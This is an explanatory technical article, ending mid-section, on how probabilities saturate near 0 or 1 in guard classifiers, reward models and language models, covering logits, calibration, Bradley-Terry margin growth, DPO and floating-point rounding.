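# Saturated probabilities in reward models, safety classifiers and language models

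## What does it mean for a probability to be saturated?

A probability is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that large changes in the evidence behind it barely move it. This happens in AI systems that compute an unbounded number and convert it to a value between 0 and 1, as safety classifiers, reward models and language models all do. Scores of 0.99995 and 0.999999998 look the same on a dashboard, but the numbers behind them are far apart, and a ranking, an alarm or further training may depend on the difference. Many near-certain scores are correct, so whether saturation does harm depends on what the evidence supports and how the score is used.

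### Three models that produce probabilities

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so token i receives probability e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j).

Language models often put nearly all the probability on one token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of the probability distribution behind each of more than a million tokens, which the open model Qwen3-8B generated while working through problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Entropy is 0 when one token holds all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For 50.64% of the tokens, it was below 0.01, which means the leading token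 had a probability above 0.998. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas often fell in this group. Words that steer an argument, such as "wait", "thus" and "suppose", had higher entropy. A fifth of all tokens had an entropy above 0.672, which is close to that of an even choice between two tokens.

A guard model is a safety classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's version with an example in which a user asks a safe question, how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives an unsafe answer, suggesting stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard writes its verdict as a single token, "safe" or "unsafe", so a developer can read the probability of "unsafe" instead of the word. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu,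 Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer keeps only the raw scores of the permitted labels and applies the softmax to those. This verdict-token probability carries more information than the word. *Tutorial*, a post by LuisVasquezBSC on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that a model that puts 60% on "unsafe" will write "unsafe" about two times in three for the same content, and "safe" otherwise.

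A reward model gives each response a score, which developers use to train another model or to pick its best output. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common Bradley-Terry form, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is the sigmoid, 1/(1+e^(−z)), of the difference z between their rewards. If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Rewards of 103 and 101 give the same probability. In training, the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's reward is called the margin, and the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of the sigmoid of its margin.

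### The logit scale

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds. It undoes the sigmoid, and it has no upper or lower limit. A softmax over two labels is the sigmoid of the difference between their raw scores, so a guard model's verdict and a reward model's preference have the same mathematical form. (Papers on language models often call the raw scores logits too. With two labels, the log-odds is the difference between them.)

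| Logit | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 148 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,026 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 485 million to 1 |

Raising the logit from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the probability. Raising it from 10 to 20 adds less than 0.00005, although the implied chance of error falls from one in 22,000 to one in 485 million. The probability for a negative logit is one minus the probability for the matching positive logit in the table, so −10 gives about 0.00005.

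### Thresholds and calibration

Microsoft Azure's model card *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes how to turn a score into a decision with a threshold. The first token's probability serves as the "unsafe" score, and the classifier flags whatever scores above a chosen value. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) judges such thresholds by two rates. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe inputs that the classifier flags, and the true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of unsafe inputs that it flags.

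Suppose a guard model screens 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, and flags 100 of the harmless prompts and 80 of the harmful ones. Its false positive rate (FPR) is 1% and its recall is 80%, but more than half of its 180 alarms are false because harmless prompts are so much more common. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but can't reduce either, so developers often set a limit on the FPR and compare recall at that limit.

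Calibration concerns the size of the scores, while thresholds depend only on their order. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the cases it scores at 0.9 should turn out positive. The standard summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Liu and colleagues compute it by sorting verdicts into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the verdicts. If 800 of 1,000 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.98 but an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 200 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 7.4%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average ECEs between 9.5% and 25.8% for ten existing guard models.

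A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. Weng and colleagues considered giving every input a score of 0.403, the share of unsafe examples in their training data. On a test set where 38.1% of inputs were unsafe, the ECE is only 2.2 percentage points, the difference between the two shares, even though harmful and harmless inputs get the same score. Conversely, a model can rank inputs well while all its probabilities are too extreme.

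### Four meanings of saturation

Researchers use the word for four conditions, and a system can be in one of them without the others.

In the narrow sense, a "saturated score" is a probability near its limit, as in the table. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes this geometrically. Once an input lies far enough from a classifier's decision boundary to score above 0.99 or so, another input ten times as far away gets a practically indistinguishable score. The scores stay in order if the software keeps enough digits, but a reader can no longer see from them how much stronger the evidence is in one case than in the other.

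Saturation can also mean a gradient near zero. A gradient measures how much an output changes when something it depends on changes slightly, and training methods use gradients to adjust a model. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.000045 at a logit of 10, although whether learning stalls there also depends on the loss. A language model's behaviour as a whole can be saturated too. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption of bounded gradients, that the gradient of the expected reward approaches zero as the probability of one outcome approaches 1, even if that outcome is not the best one.

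A probability can also be saturated because a computer has rounded it to exactly 0 or 1. The logit of 1 is infinite, so nobody can tell from a stored 1 whether the original logit was 10 or 20. Rounding to four decimals turns the probability for every logit above about 9.9 into 1. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, treat four decimals as the finest resolution at which an operator would plausibly set a threshold, and they note that recalibration cannot separate cases that have the same score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) deliberately clips probabilities in its experiments to between 0.000001 and 0.999999, because a logarithmic score would otherwise give an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 for something that then happened. This clipping gives every logit above 13.8 the same probability.

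Finally, a reward can stop distinguishing answers. Suppose a language model in training writes eight solutions to an easy problem, all of them correct, and each earns a reward of 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a training method that Wang and colleagues describe, compares each reward with the group's average. Every difference is zero, so the comparison gives no reason to favour one solution over another. A later method, DAPO, leaves out groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. This can happen without any probability being near 1. A preference probability can also be saturated while the raw rewards still separate the answers, as when a reward model puts a margin of 20 between them.

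### When near-certainty is correct

An extreme probability can be appropriate when a case is unambiguous. LuisVasquezBSC gave Llama Guard 3 a conversation in which a user asks how to kill a process in Linux and the assistant explains the relevant command. The model put the probability of "unsafe" at 0.00004, a logit of about −10.1. If that figure is well calibrated, about one in 25,000 conversations with the same score is unsafe, which seems reasonable for routine computer help. A score of 0.2 would have been worse because it would imply that one in five is unsafe.

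A probability of 0.998 may also be accurate when a language model is finishing a word. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), there is strong evidence that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are typically calibrated on the next token. A finished chatbot's answers are not always calibrated, however. In the paper's experiments, instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and reasoning step by step before answering each broke the calibration of answers.

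Near-certainty can also follow from a low base rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with no other information about a prompt should give it a 0.0001 probability of being harmful, which is a logit of −9.2. If the prompt contains a phrase that is 100 times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, then by Bayes' rule the logit rises by ln 100, or 4.6, to −4.6, and the probability becomes about 1%. Both probabilities are correct and both look like "almost certainly safe", but a monitor for rare harms has to distinguish between them.

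The base rate also matters when a model moves from its training data to real traffic. In the data for the original Llama Guard, 7,228 of 13,997 prompts were safe, so about half were unsafe. A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts might give a prompt a score of 0.99. If only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic, and harmful and harmless prompts otherwise look as they did in training, the classifier will still give that prompt 0.99, but the correct probability is about 1%.

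### When it is not

A probability near 0 or 1 is overconfident when people disagree about the right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has a prompt in its dataset asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response goes through a list of factors in 356 words, and the other essentially says, in 53 words, that it depends on the person. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer the short one. The right probability is then 0.7, a logit of 0.85, and more votes in the same proportion should not raise it. A reward model with a margin of 5 would give 0.993, as if 99 of 100 annotators agreed. A test that only checks which answer scores higher would still count this as correct, because the model picked the majority's favourite. A developer may also remove the 30 dissenting votes before training by replacing the individual votes with the majority's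 choice.

Such pairs are common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague request, and far fewer came from annotator mistakes. The reward models they tested favoured one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones. This made them too decisive on divided pairs, even though their probabilities were not saturated and averaged well below 0.99. Bradley-Terry models averaged between 0.67 and 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed, and the large reward model Skywork averaged 0.76 for whichever answer it favoured on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

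People often disagree about which policy a safety classifier should apply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. When the 8-billion-parameter version counts controversial prompts as safe, its F1 score (which combines the share of harmful prompts it flags with the share of its flags that are correct) is 82.8 on the ToxicChat benchmark and 76.0 on Aegis. When it counts them as unsafe, the scores are 68.9 and 91.4. The two benchmarks evidently follow different policies, and a probability of 0.999 for a prompt on which those policies disagree would reflect confidence in one policy more than knowledge about the prompt.

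The other common cause is an input unlike the training data. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules, are a typical example. Liu and colleagues found that the guard model WildGuard classified a set of jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its probabilities were unreliable, with an ECE of 34.9%.

The wording of the question can also affect the probability. Weng and colleagues asked seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to judge the same inputs under 15 phrasings of one safety question. The standard deviation of the probability of "unsafe" across phrasings of a single input averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark. The models made more mistakes on the inputs whose scores varied the most. A score near 1 under one phrasing may therefore depend heavily on that phrasing.

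## Why does training push scores toward 0 and 1, and when does the gradient vanish?

Training pushes scores toward 0 and 1 because the labels are 0 and 1, and the usual loss keeps falling as a score approaches its label but never reaches a minimum. The gradient shrinks as the score gets closer to its label. Whether this matters depends on whether the model is right and which loss the developer chose.

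### The gradient for two losses

Suppose a guard model gives a prompt a logit z and a probability p = sigmoid(z) of being unsafe. The label y is 1 if the prompt is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. By the chain rule, the size of that step depends on the product of two factors: how fast the loss changes with the logit, which saturation affects, and how fast the logit changes with the weight.

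Log loss, or cross-entropy, is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1−p) when it is 0. Its slope with respect to p is (p−y) / (p(1−p)). The slope of the sigmoid is p(1−p), so the two expressions cancel when multiplied, and the gradient with respect to the logit is simply

p − y.

Squared error, (p−y)², has a slope of 2(p−y) with respect to p. Nothing cancels the slope of the sigmoid here, and the gradient with respect to the logit is

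2(p − y) p(1 − p).

If the model gives a harmless prompt a logit of 10, it assigns a 99.995% probability to the prompt being unsafe, while the true label is 0. Log loss gives a gradient of 0.99995, almost the largest possible. Squared error gives 2 × 0.99995 × 0.000045, or about 0.00009. The table lists the size of the gradient at several logits, first for an unsafe prompt and then for a safe one.

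| Logit | Log loss, label 1 | Squared error, label 1 | Log loss, label 0 | Squared error, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.00009 | 0.993 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000000004 | 0.99995 | 0.00009 |

When the label is 1, both gradients vanish as the logit grows, which is harmless because the model is already right. When the label is 0, the log-loss gradient rises toward 1 as the logit grows, but the squared-error gradient peaks at about 0.30, when p is two-thirds, and then shrinks even though the error is getting worse. If training adjusted the logit directly with a step size of 1, log loss would take about 5 steps to bring it down from 10 to 5, while squared error would take about 11,000.

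A flat sigmoid doesn't by itself stop a model from learning, because under log loss, confident errors produce the largest gradients with respect to the raw score. The same is true of log loss over a softmax, where the gradient for each token's raw score is its probability minus its label, regardless of the number of tokens.

The Bradley-Terry loss is log loss with the margin d in place of the logit and a label that is always 1, because the response the annotator chose counts as the right answer. The gradient with respect to the margin is therefore sigmoid(d) − 1. Its magnitude is nearly 1 when the reward model scores the rejected response 10 points above the chosen one, and 0.000045 when it scores the chosen response 10 points higher.

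### Why margins keep growing

The Bradley-Terry loss on one pair with margin d is ln(1 + e^(−d)). It is above zero for every finite margin and falls as the margin grows, from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. If a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair without changing any ranking. Doubling them again lowers the loss further, so no finite set of rewards minimises it. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) describe preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. They prove that adding a prior to the loss gives it a finite optimum.

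Conflicting labels also put the minimum of the loss at a finite logit. In the necklace example, training on all 100 votes makes the gradients of the two camps cancel at a probability of 0.7. If the only label is the majority's choice, there is no opposing gradient. This is probably part of why base language models tend to be calibrated on the next token, since ordinary text contains many different continuations of similar passages. A guard model or reward model usually learns from far fewer examples, with one hard label for each, and may have billions of weights to fit them.

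Margins grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps. When the label is 1 and the logit z is large, the log-loss gradient has magnitude of about e^(−z), so each training step of size 1 adds about e^(−z) to the logit. The curve that grows at that rate is z = ln t, where t is the number of steps. The logit reaches about 7 after a thousand steps and about 14 after a million. It keeps growing, but each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

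In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent with log loss. Their theorem applies to separable data, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. After t steps, the weights have grown in proportion to ln t, and the training loss has fallen roughly as 1/t. The direction of the weights approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest gap.

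The same growth increases the loss from errors on new data. If the final direction misclassifies an example, that example's logit has the wrong sign and also grows in magnitude with ln t. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional image classifier that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without regularisation.

| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 400 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (norm) of last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
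| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

The network made fewer mistakes on new images as training went on, but its loss on those images more than doubled because the remaining mistakes became much more confident. If the correctly classified images contributed nothing to the loss, the wrong ones would average about 4 each at epoch 50 and about 13 at epoch 4,000. A loss of 13 means the network gave the true class a probability of about one in 440,000.

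Soudry and colleagues conclude that developers should use the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training, because the rising loss only reflects larger weights. This is good advice for someone who needs a label, but worse for someone who sets a threshold on the probability or passes the score to another system, because the rising loss then means the scores they rely on are getting worse.

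The proof extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the rest stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a whole language model. The optimiser Adam can also settle on a different direction from plain gradient descent. But the loss has no finite minimum under either optimiser, because that depends only on the loss function and the data. In practice, a penalty on large weights or stopping training early keeps the margins finite. Their size then depends partly on how long the developer trained the model, which is unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

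### Deterministic preferences and the KL penalty

Unbounded margins cause a particular problem when developers use preferences to train a language model. The usual objective rewards the model for responses with a high reward r and subtracts a penalty, τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to

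π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/τ),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the response y. If two responses differ in reward by 2, then with τ = 1 the odds between them shift by a factor of e², or 7.4. With τ = 4 they shift by a factor of only 1.6. The penalty works as intended because the difference in reward is finite.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if people always prefer one response to the other, a Bradley-Terry model can only represent this with an infinite difference in reward. Dividing infinity by τ still gives infinity, so the optimal model never produces the losing response, however large τ is.

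Small samples of labels are often unanimous, even though true unanimity may be rare. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which a true preference of 80% looks like 100% in a few data points. If three annotators each have an 80% chance of choosing the better response, all three will choose it about half the time. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which is unanimous by definition.

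Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is especially exposed to this. It skips the reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself, with the margin

d = τ × [ln(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − ln(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))].

π is the model in training, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. The bracket measures how far the log-odds between the two responses have moved from the reference model's. To reach a margin of 10, the log-odds must move by 10 if τ is 1 and by 100 if τ is 0.1, so a larger τ means less movement for the same margin. But the loss has no minimum at any finite margin, so with enough training the odds grow without limit for any τ.

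Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this with a toy problem with three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. The dataset held three comparisons, in which *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *a* beat *c*. They ran DPO for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds at each of several values of τ. In every run, the model converged to always choosing *a*. DPO may also push the probability of a response that never wins a comparison to zero. When the space of responses is large and the dataset is small, many responses will have appeared only once or twice, so a response may have no wins just because it was rarely compared.

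The logit scale also distorts smaller differences. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the logit, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. An objective that maximises logits gives the two changes equal weight, although the first affects fewer than one judgment in a hundred.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that training with a separate reward model suffers less because the reward model is underfitted. Its optimal rewards would be infinite, but regularisation keeps them finite, so the KL penalty can still balance them. If they are right, training the reward model for longer, and bringing its training loss closer to zero, could weaken the penalty's effect without any change to τ.

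Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about separate reward models. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, they argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to a fixed set of comparisons, with or without a reward model, because it doesn't sufficiently discourage responses that the data barely cover. They are concerned more with missing data than with infinite margins. The two problems can occur together, and fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

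### How wrong labels take over

Under log loss, a confident prediction that disagrees with the label gets a gradient near 1. This is useful if the model is wrong, but the gradient is the same if the label is wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 preference pairs have their labels reversed by mistake. At the start of training, every margin is near 0 and every pair has a gradient of about 0.5, so the mislabelled pairs supply 5% of the total gradient magnitude. Suppose the reward model then learns the real pattern and scores the better response 5 higher in every pair. Each of the 950 correctly labelled pairs now has a gradient of 0.0067, for a total of 6.4, while each mislabelled pair has a gradient of 0.993, for a total of 49.7. The mislabelled pairs now supply 89% of the total. If the model scores the better response 10 higher, their share rises to 99.9%.

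The effect of the mislabelled pairs depends on whether the model can tell them apart from the others. If it can't, the two groups push the same weights in opposite directions, and their gradients cancel at a margin of ln 19, or about 2.9. This margin gives a probability of 0.95, which matches the share of correct labels, so the noise has made the model calibrated. But a large model can usually find some detail that identifies each mislabelled pair, such as an odd phrase in the prompt, and learn the wrong answer for that pair alone. The data are then separable again, even with the wrong labels, and all the margins can keep growing.

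Research on image classifiers shows that networks can fit correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that a wrong label affects the gradient only through the term p − y. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) describes how correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient early in training, until their errors shrink. In *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021), a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% added label noise fitted the clean data first and had memorised almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50.

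Squared error has an advantage when labels are wrong. Its gradient is tiny when the model confidently disagrees with a label, so a wrong label has little effect once the model has learned the real pattern. The same tiny gradient makes squared error slow to correct the model's own mistakes, so whether it helps overall depends on the data. When a guard model is trained on carefully checked labels, a confident disagreement is probably the model's mistake. With preference pairs, on which annotators often disagree, the label may well be wrong.

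### Where the growth happens inside a reward model

A reward model computes a reward in two stages. A language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and a final layer takes the dot product of h with a list of weights W. The margin between the preferred and rejected responses is therefore W · (h_w − h_l), where h_w and h_l are their hidden states. It can grow because the norm of W increases, because the two hidden states move apart, or because their difference aligns better with W.

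Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that W hardly changes in length. It starts with a norm (length) of about 1 and was still near 1 after training. The gradient explains why. For W, its size is

sigmoid(−d) × ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where the second factor is the distance between the hidden states. Early in training the first factor is about 0.5, but the hidden states are close together. Later they are far apart, but the first factor has nearly vanished. At no point are both large. The hidden states take up the growth instead: the average distance between them increased throughout training, and so did its spread, with a long tail of pairs that were very far apart.

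Hong and colleagues argue that this spread is the main cause of over-optimisation, which they define as a reward model improving on data like its training set while stagnating or getting worse on other data. They trained reward models from six base models of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 51,200 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for true human preferences. Their four test sets differed in whether the prompts were new and whether the responses came from the 17 language models that wrote the training responses or from four others.

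A standard Bradley-Terry reward model's agreement with ArmoRM fell most when the response styles were new. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings match, was 0.705 on new prompts with responses from familiar models, but 0.587 with responses from unfamiliar models. The norms of the standard model's hidden states also varied more across test sets than in reward models trained with a penalty on extreme rewards.

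In a second measurement, Hong and colleagues took a published 8-billion-parameter reward model and computed the effective rank of its hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. The effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, a benchmark of pairs with subtle differences. They interpreted the difference as a sign that the model had compressed the training data into a few directions that don't describe new data well.

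Some of Hong and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the spread is the cause. A loss with extra terms that push the rewards further apart gave consistently lower accuracy than the standard loss, and a loss that stops pushing at a fixed margin sometimes did better. But a loss that divides the margin by the size of the rewards, which should remove the problem, did worse in every test. Hong and colleagues infer that the size of the hidden state carries useful information about quality. The evidence better supports restraining the growth than treating all of it as error. It also rests on agreement with ArmoRM, another reward model that may share some of the same faults.

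### Why some pairs saturate before others

The distance ‖h_w − h_l‖ also affects which pairs the model learns from. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) split the Bradley-Terry gradient for a pair into two factors: the prediction error, 1 − sigmoid(d), and the sensitivity of the margin to the model's weights. For the final layer, the sensitivity is exactly the distance between the hidden states. For the rest of the network, they show under a smoothness assumption that it is at most a constant times that distance.

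When a reward model misranks a pair of responses by 2, its prediction error is 0.88. The size of the final layer's gradient is the prediction error times the distance between the two responses' hidden states, so it is 0.88 if they are 1 apart and 17.6 if they are 20 apart. When the model ranks a pair correctly by 2, the error is only 0.12, but the gradient is still 2.4 if the hidden states are 20 apart. That pair therefore has more influence than the misranked pair whose hidden states are 1 apart.

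Close pairs are often the ones that need careful judgment. Xie and colleagues give the example of a correct piece of code paired with a nearly identical one that contains a logical error. By contrast, in another of their examples, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so the two share little text. Xie and colleagues also grouped pairs with almost the same margin from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and found that the gradient still grew with distance within each group. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients of the benchmark's four categories.

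To test whether this harms learning, they divided each pair's loss by the ratio of its distance to a running average. They trained two base models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points, while average accuracy over all categories rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points. The gains were concentrated where the distances were smallest, which fits the diagnosis.

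Distance has an even stronger effect on how quickly a margin saturates. One training step of size η on a pair changes W by η × sigmoid(−d) × (h_w − h_l). Multiplying that change by the same difference in hidden states gives the change in the pair's own margin:

η × sigmoid(−d) × ‖h_w − h_l‖².

At the same margin, a pair whose hidden states are 20 apart therefore moves 400 times as far as a pair whose hidden states are 1 apart, even before the rest of the network adjusts. The refusal and the harmful answer may reach a probability of 0.9999 while the two pieces of code are still near 0.5. Annotators may have been equally sure about both pairs, in which case the difference in scores would mostly reflect how far apart the hidden states are within each pair.

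## What is lost when a computer rounds a score to exactly 0 or 1?

When a computer rounds a probability to exactly 1, it loses the record of how strong the evidence was, and sometimes the gradient too. Under log loss, a confident mistake produces a gradient near 1, but only if the computer can still distinguish the probability from 1. That depends on the number format and the order of the calculations.

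### Spacing near 1 and near 0

A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. A format with m mantissa bits divides the interval between two neighbouring powers of 2 into 2^m equal steps. The steps have size 2^(−m) between 1 and 2, and half that size between 0.5 and 1.

Bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format for training language models, has 7 mantissa bits. Its largest value below 1 is 1 − 1/256, or about 0.9961, and any probability above 1 − 1/512, the midpoint between that value and 1, rounds to 1. The sigmoid of a logit z is 1/(1+e^z) below 1, so it rounds to 1 when z exceeds ln 511, or about 6.2. For a format with m mantissa bits, the limit is ln(2^(m+2) − 1).

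| Format | Mantissa bits | Largest value below 1 | Sigmoid rounds to 1 above logit | Full precision near 0 down to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.9961 | 6.2 | −87 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.9995 | 8.3 | −9.7 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.99999994 | 17.3 | −87 |
| float64 | 52 | 1 − 1.1 × 10^(−16) | 37.4 | −708 |

These limits assume that the software rounds only the final result. Standard softmax code also rounds the denominator, 1 + e^(−z), and the gaps between representable numbers are twice as large just above 1 as just below it. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) therefore gives slightly lower limits of 5.5 in bfloat16, 16.6 in float32 and 36.7 in float64.

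Probabilities often exceed the bfloat16 limit. Rounding to bfloat16 would turn about half of the leading token probabilities that Wang and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B into exactly 1.

The gaps between representable numbers shrink near 0, so the same format keeps far more detail there than near 1. Suppose a guard model gives two prompts logits of 10 and 20. In bfloat16, P(unsafe) rounds to 1 for both, but P(safe) is 0.000045 for the first and 0.000000002 for the second. A developer who stores P(safe) can recover each logit to within about 0.004. The software has to compute P(safe) directly, as the sigmoid of the negated logit, because subtracting the rounded P(unsafe) from 1 gives 0. Storing P(safe) helps less in float16, which starts to lose digits when the logit exceeds 9.7 and rounds P(safe) to 0 when the logit exceeds about 17.

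### Logits come in steps too

Storing the logit avoids the limit at 1, but bfloat16 logits are coarse. Adjacent values are about 0.03 apart between 4 and 8, 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, and 0.5 apart between 64 and 128. If a reward model gives two responses rewards of 20.07 and 20.18, bfloat16 stores both as 20.125 and the margin of 0.11 disappears. Rewards of 20.05 and 20.10 are stored as 20 and 20.125, which increases their margin from 0.05 to 0.125.

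Such ties can change what a language model writes. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the small model TinyLlama on 100 school maths problems in bfloat16 and in float16, always taking the highest-scoring token. The two formats gave different outputs for 59 problems. In 30 of these, the top two tokens had equal bfloat16 scores. Recomputing the last layer in float32 whenever the top two scores were within 0.001 raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of graphics processor. The benefit disappeared when the processor handled eight or more requests at once, because errors from earlier layers then dominated.

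Coarse steps also mean that adding the same constant to every raw score can change the resulting probabilities. In exact arithmetic, this shift leaves a softmax unchanged, just as rewards of 103 and 101 give the same preference as 3 and 1. But in bfloat16 the steps between representable numbers are 64 times as large around 101 as they are just above 1, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't penalize all the rewards drifting upward together.

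Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues studied this drift in language models in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026). They trained small models for very long runs at a high learning rate, using different number formats for the output layer. The run with a pure bfloat16 output layer broke down first, a mixed-precision run broke down later, and the float32 run stayed stable. The raw scores also grew in the float32 run, so growth alone doesn't explain the breakdowns. In the lower-precision runs, rounding error in the scores rose by orders of magnitude before each breakdown.

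### Computing the loss from the logit

Suppose a guard model gives a harmless prompt a logit of 20 for being harmful, and p is the corresponding probability. The correct log loss is −ln(1−p), which is almost exactly 20, and its gradient with respect to the logit is almost exactly 1. If the program first computes p in float32, p rounds to 1, so 1−p is 0 and the loss is infinite.

PyTorch, the most common deep-learning library, has a loss function called *BCELoss* that takes a probability. According to its documentation, the function guards against this by never letting a logarithm fall below −100, so the loss in the example is 100 instead of infinity, which is still wrong. The gradient is a more serious problem. By the chain rule, the program multiplies the slope of the loss by the slope of the sigmoid, p(1−p). With p rounded to 1, the sigmoid's slope is 0, so the logit gets no gradient and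 the example does nothing to correct the model's extreme error, despite the very large loss.

A developer who trains this way can correct extreme misses but not equally extreme false alarms. If the model gives a harmful prompt a logit of −20, float32 can store the resulting probability of 0.000000002, and the gradient is nearly −1, as it should be.

Computing the loss directly from the logit, without forming the probability, avoids this loss of information. For a harmless prompt, the log loss is ln(1+e^z), which equals z + ln(1+e^(−z)). At a logit of 20 this is 20 plus about 0.000000002, and no step overflows or reaches 0. The gradient is p − y, which is 1 here. PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss* combines the sigmoid and the loss in this way, and its documentation recommends it as more stable than computing them separately. The Bradley-Terry loss, ln(1+e^(−d)), should be computed the same way.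 An appendix to *TwinTURBO* (2025) states that for very negative inputs, the logarithm of the sigmoid is practically equal to the input.

The version for many tokens is the log-sum-exp trick, which *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyses in detail. Take two raw scores of 100 and 90:

1. Computing e^100 directly overflows float32, whose limit is about e^88.
2. Subtracting the larger score from both gives 0 and −10.
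3. The exponentials are now 1 and 0.000045, and their sum is 1.000045.
4. The logarithm of each probability is the shifted score minus the logarithm of that sum: −0.000045 for the first token and −10.000045 for the second.

### What clamping does to the gradient

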